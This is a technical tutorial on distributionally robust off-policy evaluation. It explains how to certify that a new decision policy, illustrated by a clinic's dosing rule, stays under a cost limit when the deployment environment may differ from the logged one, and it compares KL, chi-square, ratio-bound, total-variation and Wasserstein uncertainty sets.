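# Distributionally robust off-policy evaluation: certifying a cost limit when the deployment environment may differ from the logs

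## Certifying a cost limit from logs when the environment may change

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under a different rule. Hospitals, lenders, advertisers and welfare agencies can use it to judge a new rule before they apply it to anyone. Standard methods assume that the new rule will run in the environment that produced the records. Distributionally robust OPE drops this assumption and bounds the rule's performance over a set of possible environments. The bound is useful when an organisation has set a limit on harm or expense and wants evidence, before deployment, that a new rule will stay within that limit.

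Taufiq (2025) gives the usual motivation for off-policy evaluation in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. A doctor would ideally test a new treatment in a randomised trial, but trials can be slow, expensive or unethical, while records of patients on the standard treatment already exist.

### Policies, costs and the limit

A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, generated the actions in the data. The target policy, $\pi$, is the candidate for deployment.

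In a contextual bandit, each case arrives with a context $X$ (a patient's age and history, say), the policy picks an action $A$, and a cost $C$ follows. One decision settles the case and has no influence on the next one. Treatment over several days does not fit this picture, because today's dose affects tomorrow's condition. A Markov decision process (MDP) does: the environment is in a state $s$, the action $a$ incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A contextual bandit is an MDP with a single step. Over $T$ steps the expected cumulative cost of the policy is

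$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $P$ now stands for the whole environment: which cases arrive, what each action costs, and where it leads. Some authors let the sum run forever and multiply later costs by powers of a discount factor $\gamma<1$.

The cost limit $\kappa$ is the highest expected cost that the deployed policy may have. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which a policy is feasible if $J(\pi,P)\le\kappa$. This limits only the average, so individual runs of a feasible policy can still far exceed $\kappa$. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) therefore defines safety separately for runs and policies. A run is unsafe if its own total cost exceeds the budget, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within the budget.

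Suppose a clinic wants to deploy a new dosing rule. A case costs 1 if the patient comes to harm and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the harm rate. In the nominal environment, which generated the log, 90% of cases are routine, and the new rule would harm the patient in 3% of them. The other 10% are unusual, and the rule would harm the patient in 23% of those. The overall harm rate is therefore $0.9\times 3\%+0.1\times 23\%=5\%$. The clinic's limit is 10%, so the rule passes if nothing changes, but the 5% average combines two groups whose harm rates differ almost eightfold.

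### Estimating the cost from the log

The clinic cannot read the 5% off its records, since the old rule chose the doses. Importance weighting corrects for this. Each logged cost counts more if the target policy favours the logged action more than the logging policy did, and less if it favours it less:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\,C_i .$$

If the old rule gave a certain dose with probability 0.2 and the new rule would give it with probability 0.6, each case with that dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. When a run has many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds on an estimator that uses these weights.

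The formula gives the right answer on average under two conditions. One is overlap, which means that in every context the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger assumption that the logging policy gives every action at least a fixed probability $\eta>0$ in every context, which also keeps the weights bounded.

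The other condition is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that, given the recorded context, the logged action doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe how this condition fails in sepsis treatment. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics, and the hospital's records may not mention the heart failure. An analyst would then blame late antibiotics for some deaths that heart failure helped to cause. Namkoong and colleagues think violations are nearly universal in observational data with an unknown logging policy, and they show that when hidden factors affect every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. An automated logging policy with recorded inputs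 and probabilities is a much better starting point, though they note that even automated systems at technology firms often use features that nobody logs.

### What a high-confidence bound covers

An estimate of 5% from a finite log could come from a policy whose true cost is 11%. A high-confidence upper bound deals with this possibility. It is a number $\overline J_0$, computed from the log, that satisfies

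$$\Pr\big(\overline J_0\ge J(\pi,P_0)\big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal environment and the probability is over the random draw of the log. The simplest construction uses Hoeffding's inequality. If every weighted cost lies between 0 and $B$, adding $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to the average gives a valid bound. Suppose the clinic's weights never exceed 5 and its weighted average comes out at exactly 5%. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 10,000 logged cases the margin is 6.1 percentage points, and the bound of 11.1% fails the limit. With 40,000 cases the margin halves and the same policy passes at 8.1%.

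Long runs are harder because products of ratios can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues took 100,000 runs of mountain car, a toy control problem, with 20 steps per run and rewards scaled so that the true answer had to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest weighted reward in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about $10^{9.4}$, and Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for it. The resulting 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, which is valid but vacuous, since the answer was already known to be at least 0. Thomas and colleagues' own inequality, which cuts off extreme weighted rewards, gave a lower bound of 0.154 on the same data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that analysts use normal approximations instead. With these, the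 promised $1-\alpha$ confidence holds only approximately.

Thomas and colleagues bound expected reward from below, as is usual in this literature. To bound expected cost from above, let $c_{\max}$ be the largest possible cost and define the reward as $c_{\max}-c$. A lower bound $L$ on expected reward then gives an upper bound $c_{\max}-L$ on expected cost. The costs need to be converted to rewards before weighting. Cutting off large weighted rewards can only lower their mean, so the lower bound stays valid. It also stays valid when overlap is missing, because an action absent from the log contributes zero reward. With unconverted costs, both cutoffs and missing overlap can make the estimated cost too low. If the new dosing rule uses a dose that the old rule never gave, the harm from that dose contributes nothing to the weighted average, and the "upper bound" can fall below the true cost.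 Converting first avoids this because the unseen dose then counts as certain harm. The converted estimate can be noisier when harm is rare, because nearly every case now has a nonzero value.

### What changes when the environment changes

None of these methods protects against a change in the environment. The correct importance weight for a logged run is its probability under deployment divided by its probability under logging. Both probabilities include the chance of the starting state and of each transition, which depend on the environment. If the environment stays the same, these factors cancel and only the policy ratios remain. If deployment happens under a different $P$, the weight must also include the ratio of these factors, which we can't compute from the log alone.

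Collecting more data does not solve this problem, because as the log grows, $\overline J_0$ can converge to $J(\pi,P_0)$, the policy's cost in the environment that produced the logs. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that evaluation stays difficult even when the logging and target policies are identical, because the policy may visit quite different states in the changed environment. The same problem arises when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) motivate *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* with the observation that policies that respect a limit in simulation may break it in reality. According to the literature review in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026), most methods still do not solve this problem.

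Environments can change in several ways, and the differences matter because a bound against one kind of change may be worthless against another.

- **Covariate shift** changes which cases occur, while the outcome of each action in a given context stays the same. If the clinic opens a branch where 40% of cases are unusual, the harm rate becomes $0.6\times3\%+0.4\times23\%=11\%$, over the limit, although the rule treats every individual patient exactly as well as before. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, has this kind of change in mind when he mentions welfare programmes that officials design in one set of counties and run in others.
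- **Outcome shift**, also called concept drift, changes what an action does in a given context. Suppose the mix of patients stays put but a reformulated drug raises harm in routine cases from 3% to 9%. The overall rate is then 10.4%. Blanchet and colleagues trace such shifts to cultural, political or environmental factors that differ between populations and that no one has recorded, so the decision maker cannot simply model them.
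- **Transition shift** changes the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and so arises only with more than one step. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. Their positions differ at every step, yet nothing has shifted. If they start moving two cells at a time, the transitions have shifted.

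The word "shift" can mislead beyond the obstacle example. In offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logs, authors often use "distributional shift" for the mismatch between the states in the log and the states that the new policy would visit. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a change in the environment, and it requires different remedies, namely better overlap or more data. Their taxonomy also includes changes that the three headings above leave out, such as a new sensor, or cheaper hardware that alters the actions a policy actually outputs. None of the selected studies they mapped had tested either.

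### The robust certificate

Some restriction on the change is unavoidable. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, observe that if the environment can change arbitrarily, future performance could be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, whatever the past data look like. The analyst therefore names an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, a collection of environments against which the certificate must hold. Usually $\mathcal U$ contains every environment within some distance, the radius, of the nominal one. The worst-case cost is the highest expected cost of the target policy over the set, and a robust certificate is a number $\overline J$, computed from the log, such that

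$$\Pr\Big(\overline J\ \ge\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal U}J(\pi,P)\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

As before, the probability is over the log, which still comes from $P_0$. The analyst does not know $P_0$, so they cannot tell exactly which environments are in a set centred on it. They must estimate both the set and the worst case within it from the same finite data.

If the clinic deploys a rule only when $\overline J\le\kappa$, and the deployment environment lies in $\mathcal U$, then the probability that it deploys a rule that breaks the limit is at most $\alpha$. This probability accounts only for randomness in the log, so a 95% certificate gives 95% protection against an unlucky log but none against an environment outside $\mathcal U$. Haroon and Fleming explain, for a certificate of the same logical form, that the guarantee limits the probability of both issuing a certificate and being wrong, but not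 the share of issued certificates that are wrong, which can exceed $\alpha$ when few candidates pass.

Haroon and Fleming's work also shows why it matters what a certificate covers. They certify that a selected training set contains at most a given fraction of unsafe runs, but they do not bound the costs of policies trained on that set. They report that these costs stay within budget on twelve of fifteen benchmark tasks, which is useful evidence about the policies.

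The purpose of the uncertainty set also needs checking, because a bound called "distributionally robust" may still assume that the environment never changes. The mathematics is nearly identical whether the set is meant to cover sampling error or a change in the environment. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gao, 2020) chooses the size of its sets of distributions so that the worst case over the set serves as a confidence bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise introduces the set as all transition probabilities that are plausible given a dataset. A set built only to cover sampling error can shrink towards a single point as the log grows, but a set meant to cover next year's patients cannot, since no amount of last year's data rules out a change.

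For the clinic, suppose $\mathcal U$ contains every environment in which unusual cases make up at most 30% of the total and the harm rate within each group is the same as in the logs. The worst-case harm rate is then $0.7\times3\%+0.3\times23\%=9\%$. This is below the limit, but it leaves only one percentage point for sampling error, compared with five at the nominal rate of 5%.

### Similar names for different things

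"Doubly robust" estimators combine a model of outcomes with a model of the logging probabilities, and they converge to the right answer if either model does. They protect against the analyst's modelling errors but, as Blanchet and colleagues note, not against a change in the environment. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) combine both kinds of protection in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, which uses a doubly robust method to estimate a policy's worst-case value under such a change.

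"Distributional" reinforcement learning is different again, because it estimates the whole probability distribution of the cumulative reward, where ordinary methods estimate only the mean. *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) defines the OPE counterpart, distributional OPE, as estimating the distribution of outcomes that a target policy would produce. This adds nothing for the clinic's harm indicator, since the mean of a 0–1 variable determines its distribution, but for costs that vary in size it can reveal rare, very large costs that an acceptable average hides. The estimated distribution still describes a single environment unless the method also allows for change. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) does this by constructing a confidence band around the whole distribution of returns, then widening the band by a fixed $\epsilon$ on each side to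 cover a second environment whose distribution function differs from the first by at most $\epsilon$.

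## Sets of possible environments and the worst-case cost in each

The worst-case cost depends heavily on which environments the analyst puts in the uncertainty set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two extremes. If the set contains a single known distribution, the worst case is the ordinary expected cost. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the worst case is the highest possible cost, which for the clinic is a harm rate of 100%. The five sets below lie between these extremes.

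Suppose each case involves one decision, and any part of the environment may change, including the mix of patients and the effects of the doses. Suppose also that the analyst knows the nominal environment exactly, which leaves the problem of estimating it from a log for later. Let $C$ be the target policy's cost in a random case, between 0 and $c_{\max}$, and let $\mathbb E_0$ denote an average in the nominal environment. A new environment gives each kind of case a weight $w$ (also called a density ratio), which is its new probability divided by its nominal probability. The weights average 1 in the nominal environment, and the new expected cost is $\mathbb E_0[wC]$. For example, if the clinic's harmful cases get a weight of 2, the harm rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the weight of the harmless cases must fall to $0.90/0.95\approx0.95$.

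Three of the sets (ratio bound, Kullback-Leibler and chi-square) limit how far the weights may differ from 1. For these, the worst case depends only on the nominal distribution of $C$, as long as the policy always takes the same action in a given context. If the policy randomises, the formulas still give valid upper bounds, but the bounds may be loose because they also allow for changes in the policy's own random draws, which the environment cannot affect.

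### The ratio bound and the costliest tail

The simplest restriction is a limit on every weight,

$$\frac1\Lambda\le w\le\Lambda ,$$

where $\Lambda\ge1$. With $\Lambda=2$, no kind of case may become more than twice as common or less than half as common. Bennett and colleagues place this limit on transition probabilities. They adapt it from the marginal sensitivity model, which causal-inference researchers use to ask how much an unrecorded factor could distort a result.

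The worst case uses an average called conditional value at risk (CVaR). $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C)$ is the average cost of the costliest fraction $\tau$ of cases, or formally

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C)=\min_{b}\Big\{b+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb E_0[(C-b)_+]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bennett and colleagues state the worst case for rewards. For costs it becomes

$$\sup_{P}\mathbb E_P[C]=\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E_0[C]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\Lambda)}(C).$$

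To see why, start by giving every case the smallest weight allowed, $1/\Lambda$. This uses up $1/\Lambda$ of the total probability and contributes the first term. The remaining $1-1/\Lambda$ does the most damage if it all goes to the costliest cases, each of which can take an extra weight of $\Lambda-1/\Lambda$ before it reaches the upper limit. The remainder therefore covers a fraction

$$\frac{1-1/\Lambda}{\Lambda-1/\Lambda}=\frac1{1+\Lambda}$$

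of the cases, and their average cost is the CVaR in the second term.

For the clinic with $\Lambda=2$, the costliest third of cases contains all the harm, so its harm rate is $5\%\times3=15\%$. The worst case is halfway between 5% and 15%, which is 10%, equal to the clinic's limit. With $\Lambda=4$, the costliest fifth has a harm rate of 25%, and the worst case is $\frac14\times5\%+\frac34\times25\%=20\%$. Both worst cases are $\Lambda$ times the nominal rate, which holds for any 0–1 cost as long as the nominal harm rate is at most $1/(1+\Lambda)$.

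### Kullback-Leibler divergence: from all distributions to one number

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence limits the weights on average and puts no fixed cap on any one of them. It is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb E_P[\log w]=\mathbb E_0[w\log w],$$

which is zero when the two environments agree and grows as they move apart. The KL set of radius $\delta$ contains every $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\le\delta$. A rare case may get a very large weight in this set, provided that it stays fairly rare. The order of the arguments matters. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in a survey also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the set with $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P)\le\delta$ separately, because it contains different distributions.

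Finding the worst case seems to require a search over infinitely many distributions. A dual formula replaces it with a search over one positive number:

$$\sup_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\mathbb E_P[C]=\inf_{a>0}\Big\{a\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{C/a}\big]+a\delta\Big\}.$$

The derivation is short. For any $a>0$, let $P_a$ be the distribution that gives each case the weight

$$w_a=\frac{e^{C/a}}{\mathbb E_0[e^{C/a}]} .$$

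The weight that $P$ gives a case relative to $P_0$ equals its weight relative to $P_a$ times $w_a$. Taking logarithms, averaging under $P$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_P[C]=a\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+a\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{C/a}\big]-a\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_a).$$

In the KL set, the first term is at most $a\delta$, and the last term can only lower the total because a KL divergence is never negative. Every $a$ therefore gives an upper bound on the expected cost of every environment in the set. The smallest of these bounds is exact. If we choose $a$ so that $\mathrm{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_0)=\delta$ and set $P=P_a$, the last term vanishes and the first equals $a\delta$, so the expected cost under $P_a$, which is in the set, equals the bound.

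The worst environment is thus $P_a$, which multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, an operation called exponential tilting. A small $a$ puts most of the probability on the highest-cost cases, while a large $a$ changes little. Blanchet and colleagues show that this worst-case distribution is unique. They work with rewards, so their tilt favours low values. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses the same principle in the opposite direction. Among all densities on an interval with a given mean, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the paper's reference density is an exponential tilt of that reference density.

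For the clinic with $\delta=0.2$, the best value of $a$ is about 0.565. It gives harmful cases a weight of 4.7 and harmless ones a weight of 0.80, which raises the harm rate to about 24%. A poorly chosen $a$ still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. For example, $a=1$ gives 28%.

No suitable $a$ exists once the radius is large enough to allow all the probability to fall on the highest-cost nominal outcome. Blanchet and colleagues treat this as the case where the dual variable is zero, and the worst environment is the nominal one restricted to that outcome. For the clinic, this happens at $\delta=-\log0.05\approx3.0$, where the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

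When the radius is small, a simpler expression is close to the exact answer:

$$\sup_P\mathbb E_P[C]\approx\mathbb E_0[C]+\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_0(C)} ,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the nominal variance. Kuhn and colleagues show that the expression is exact at every radius if the nominal distribution is Gaussian and the cost is linear, in which case the worst distribution is the same bell curve with a higher mean. Rare harm is far from Gaussian, and here the approximation errs in the dangerous direction. At $\delta=0.01$ it gives the clinic 8.1%, when the exact worst case is 8.4%. At $\delta=0.2$ it gives 19%, about five points too low. It is useful for seeing how the bound grows with the radius, but a certificate should use the exact dual.

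### Chi-square divergence and the variance of the cost

The chi-square divergence is the nominal variance of the weights, and the set of radius $\rho$ contains the environments with

$$\mathbb E_0[(w-1)^2]\le\rho .$$

Kuhn and colleagues show that this divergence equals the largest value, over all bounded functions of a case, of the squared difference between the function's two means divided by its nominal variance. Applying this to the cost itself gives

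$$\mathbb E_P[C]\le\mathbb E_0[C]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_0(C)} .$$

The bound is exact if the weights that would achieve it,

$$w=1+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}_0(C)}}\,\big(C-\mathbb E_0[C]\big),$$

are all at least zero. At large radii the cheapest cases can get negative weights, which no environment can have, and the bound is then too high. The exact worst case at any radius follows from the general dual in Kuhn and colleagues' survey, after solving for one of its two variables:

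$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb E_0\big[(C-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

The clinic's cost has variance $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$, so at $\rho=0.1$ the worst-case harm rate is $0.05+\sqrt{0.00475}$, or about 12%. The weights stay nonnegative up to $\rho=19$, where the worst-case rate is 100%.

With $\rho=2\delta$, the square-root bound is the same as the small-radius approximation for KL, because the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence for small changes. The two differ for large changes, since the worst-case weights grow linearly with the cost in the chi-square set and exponentially in the KL set. Some papers define the chi-square divergence with a factor of ½ in front. A radius of 0.1 in those papers is a radius of 0.2 here, and the clinic's worst case becomes 15%.

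### Outcomes that never occur in the nominal environment

Distributions in these three sets can make existing outcomes more common but cannot introduce new ones. Under the ratio bound, a new outcome's probability is at most $\Lambda$ times zero, which is zero. For KL and chi-square, Kuhn and colleagues attribute the restriction to how fast the divergence grows with the weight. Each divergence is the nominal average of a penalty, $w\log w-w+1$ for KL and $(w-1)^2$ for chi-square, and both penalties grow faster than $w$ itself. An outcome with zero nominal probability would need an infinite weight, so giving it any probability makes the divergence infinite.

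The restriction becomes dangerous when an analyst replaces the nominal environment with the log. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) gives the worst distribution for a KL-penalised version of this problem, which reweights the observed data points and assigns zero probability to everything else. If none of the logged cases involved harm, harm has zero probability under every reweighting. In the dual formula, every logged $C$ is then 0, so $\log\mathbb E_0[e^{C/a}]=0$, and the infimum of the remaining term $a\delta$ over $a$ is zero for any radius.

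Suppose the dosing rule's true nominal harm rate is 1%, and the clinic has 100 logged cases in which the doses came from the rule itself. The chance that the log contains no harm is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it contains none, the plug-in worst case is 0% however large the radius $\delta$ is, while the true worst case at $\delta=0.2$ is about 12%, which is over the clinic's limit. The analyst therefore needs an upper confidence bound on the nominal harm rate before allowing for any change in the environment.

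The same problem can occur even when the log contains some harm. If treatment costs can reach 1,000 but the largest in the log is 200, the plug-in bound cannot exceed 200. Even if the nominal environment is known perfectly, these sets exclude any outcome that is impossible in it. Excluding such outcomes may be reasonable if only the mix of familiar patients changes, but not if a new drug interaction could cause a kind of injury that the clinic has never seen.

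### Total variation: replacing some of the cases

The total variation distance between two environments is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. When the weights exist, it equals $\frac12\mathbb E_0|w-1|$. Its penalty, $\frac12|w-1|$, grows only in proportion to the weight, so a new outcome adds a finite amount to the distance. The set of radius $r$ can therefore include outcomes that the nominal environment never produces. Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case as

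$$\sup_P\mathbb E_P[C]=r\,c_{\max}+(1-r)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(C),$$

provided that $c_{\max}$ is a cost that can really occur. In the worst environment, the cheapest fraction $r$ of cases disappears and the same number of cases with the maximum cost takes its place. The CVaR is the average cost of the cases that stay. For the clinic with $r=0.05$, 5% of all cases change from harmless to harmful, and the harm rate rises from 5% to 10%. If the nominal harm rate were zero, the worst case would be 5%, where the KL set would give zero.

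This set is suitable when most cases will be like the old ones but a small share could be anything. Kuhn and colleagues connect it to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fraction $r$ of the data comes from an arbitrary source. The size of the set is also easy to explain to a doctor or manager, since $r$ is a share of cases. Its weakness is that the replaced cases are assumed to incur the maximum cost, so even a small $r$ can exhaust the budget when $c_{\max}$ is very large compared with ordinary costs.

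Kuhn and colleagues point out that many papers on total variation restrict the set to distributions over outcomes with positive nominal probability. The formula then uses the highest cost among those outcomes instead of $c_{\max}$, and the zero-harm problem returns. An analyst who chose total variation to allow for new outcomes should check that the software or theorem uses the unrestricted set.

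### Wasserstein distance: moving cases

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the cases are. Its first-order version is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the nominal distribution into the new one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses it to bound policy values when both contexts and costs may shift. The paper criticizes KL divergence for ignoring the geometry of the outcomes and for becoming infinite when the two distributions have different supports. If every logged patient was 64 and every new patient is 65, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance in age is one year.

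Let $z$ describe a case, $c(z)$ its cost under the target policy, and $d(z,z')$ the distance between two cases. Under mild conditions, the worst case over a Wasserstein set of radius $r$ is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb E_0\Big[\sup_{z}\big(c(z)-\lambda\,d(z,Z)\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $Z$ is a random nominal case. For each nominal case, the inner supremum finds the place to move it that gives the highest cost after a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a simpler bound holds:

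$$\sup_P\mathbb E_P[C]\le\min\big\{\mathbb E_0[C]+L\,r,\;c_{\max}\big\}.$$

Suppose the clinic's harm rate depends only on age, rises by at most 0.4 percentage points per year of age, and stays the same at each age after deployment. If the patients' ages may shift by five years on average, the overall harm rate can rise from 5% to at most 7%.

The calculation works because the harm rate changes gradually with age. Individual outcomes jump between 0 and 1, and if $d$ compares only recorded characteristics, an almost identical patient may have the opposite outcome. Then no finite $L$ exists, and if a harmful case lies arbitrarily close to every harmless one, the worst case is 100% at any positive radius. The analyst can avoid this by including the outcome in the distance. If $d$ is the difference in cost, a radius of 0.05 gives the clinic a worst case of 10%, the same as for total variation.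 Total variation is a special case of the Wasserstein distance, in which any two different cases are a distance of 1 apart. A Wasserstein set therefore takes more work to specify than the other sets, because the analyst must decide which patients count as similar and how quickly costs can change between them.

### The same change in different sets

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each set, so the numbers above do not show that one set is safer than another. A fairer comparison starts from a specific change, such as the covariate shift at the clinic's new branch, which raises the share of unusual cases from 10% to 40%. Unusual cases then get a weight of 4 and routine cases a weight of 2/3, and these weights determine how large each set must be to contain the branch.

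| Set | Size used above | Worst-case harm rate | Size needed to contain the branch | Worst-case harm rate at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | $\Lambda=2$ | 10% | $\Lambda=4$ | 20% |
| KL | $\delta=0.2$ | 24% | $\delta=0.31$ | 29% |
| Chi-square | $\rho=0.1$ | 12% | $\rho=1.0$ | 27% |
| Total variation | $r=0.05$ | 10% | $r=0.30$ | 35% |

The true harm rate at the branch is 11%, so all these bounds hold there, but even the tightest is almost twice that rate. The ratio bound is tightest here because no weight in the branch exceeds 4 and the bound rules out larger weights everywhere else. A different change can reverse the order. If a group grows from 1% to 5% of the population, the ratio bound needs $\Lambda=5$ and gives 25%, while total variation needs only $r=0.04$ and gives 9%.

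All four bounds are loose for the same reason. The branch has more unusual patients, but the sets also contain environments in which, within both groups, the extra probability goes only to patients whom the rule harms. The definitions do not distinguish a change in which patients arrive from a change in how the doses affect them. If the clinic has good reason to think that the drug will work as before, it cannot use that knowledge to tighten these bounds.

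## Estimating worst-case cost from logs of one-step decisions

The worst-case formulas assume that the nominal distribution of the target policy's cost is known. The clinic has only records from its old rule, so it must estimate the worst case from those. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to do this for the KL set. Blanchet and colleagues, the same four authors, improved the method in a longer paper. Both papers assume that the analyst knows the logging probabilities. Their formulas are for rewards, and the formulas below restate them for costs.

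### The self-normalised estimator

The KL dual depends on the nominal environment only through $\mathbb E_0[e^{C/a}]$. Importance weighting can estimate this average, because it corrects the mean of any function of the cost. The procedure has four steps.

1. Give each logged case its usual importance weight, $w_i=\pi(A_i\mid X_i)/\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)$. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, as Blanchet and colleagues assume, the weight is $1/\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)$ when the logged action matches the policy's choice and 0 otherwise.
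2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the results $\tilde w_i$ add up to 1.
3. Insert the weighted average in the dual:

$$\hat J_\delta=\inf_{a>0}\Big\{a\log\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i\,e^{C_i/a}+a\delta\Big\}.$$

4. Find the best $a$ by Newton's method.

The expression in braces is convex in $a$, and its derivatives have a simple meaning. For a given $a$, tilt the weighted log exponentially towards high costs. Let $D_a$ be the KL divergence of the tilted log from the untilted one, and $V_a$ the variance of the cost in the tilted log. The first derivative is $\delta-D_a$ and the second is $V_a/a^3$, so Newton's update is

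$$a\leftarrow a+\frac{(D_a-\delta)\,a^3}{V_a}.$$

If the tilted log is farther than $\delta$ from the original, the update raises $a$, which reduces the tilt. The updates stop when the distance equals $\delta$.

Suppose the weighted log gives the clinic's true harm rate of 5%, and $\delta=0.2$. The small-radius approximation gives a starting value of $a=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C)/(2\delta)}\approx0.345$. The updates then give 0.443, 0.521, 0.558 and 0.565, and the worst-case harm rate at the last value is 24%. If we start from $a=1$ instead, the first update gives $-0.44$, which is not allowed, so software has to keep $a$ positive.

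The same normalised weights work in other duals. Blanchet and colleagues extend the method to a family of divergences that includes chi-square, where the weighted average of $(C_i-\eta)_+^2$ replaces the nominal average. Wasserstein sets are harder because moving a patient to a different context may change the dose the policy would give, and the log does not show how that patient would have responded to the new dose.

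### The limit theorem and its assumptions

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat J_\delta$ is approximately normal in large logs. If $J_\delta$ is the true worst-case cost and $a^*>0$ the best dual value, then

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat J_\delta-J_\delta)\Rightarrow\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad
\sigma^2=(a^*)^2\,\mathbb E_0\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\left(\frac{e^{C/a^*}}{\mathbb E_0[e^{C/a^*}]}-1\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

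The fraction inside the large brackets is the weight of a case in the worst environment. The factor in front of the brackets is large when the old rule seldom took the new rule's action. The estimate is therefore least precise when the worst environment gives large weight to patients for whom the old rule seldom chose the new rule's dose.

Suppose the old rule chose the new rule's dose 20% of the time for every kind of patient. A log of 10,000 cases then contains about 2,000 cases where the doses match, and about 100 of those involve harm. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the nominal harm rate, 0.6 for the worst case at $\delta=0.01$, and 1.1 at $\delta=0.2$. At $\delta=0.01$, an estimate equal to the true worst case of 8.4% gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 9.4%, just inside the clinic's limit.

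The theorem assumes there is no hidden confounding, because weighting is invalid otherwise. It also assumes overlap, which bounds $1/\pi_0$ and therefore the variance. The next assumption is that costs are bounded, which limits the search because the best $a$ cannot exceed $c_{\max}/\delta$. The last assumption depends on the type of cost. A continuous cost must have a density above some fixed positive number over its whole range, in every context and for every action, which keeps the best $a$ away from zero. If the cost takes finitely many values, each value must have at least some fixed positive probability. The best $a$ can then be zero, but when it is, the probability that the estimate exactly equals the highest cost approaches 1 as the log grows.

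The density assumption matters most for costs with a long tail. If a hospital bill could reach a million dollars but hardly ever exceeds ten thousand, the density near a million is almost zero. The theorem may still hold, but the normal approximation could need an enormous log to be accurate. Blanchet and colleagues note that without the assumption, the best guaranteed rate in a related prediction problem can be much slower than $1/\sqrt n$. Within their family of divergences, this rate gets slower as the divergence approaches KL.

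Two errors make the estimate too low. The first is a small-sample bias, which arises because minimising over $a$ favours values where noise lowers the expression. The logarithm adds to this bias. The second error arises when overlap fails, meaning that the new rule would give some patients a dose the old rule never gave. The normalised weights then treat those patients as if they were like the rest. For ordinary importance weighting, converting costs to rewards made unseen doses count as certain harm. The conversion has no effect here, because adding a constant to every cost adds the same constant to the KL bound. A cautious analyst can instead add those patients as a separate share of cases with the maximum cost.

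### Where the weight goes, and why it must be normalised

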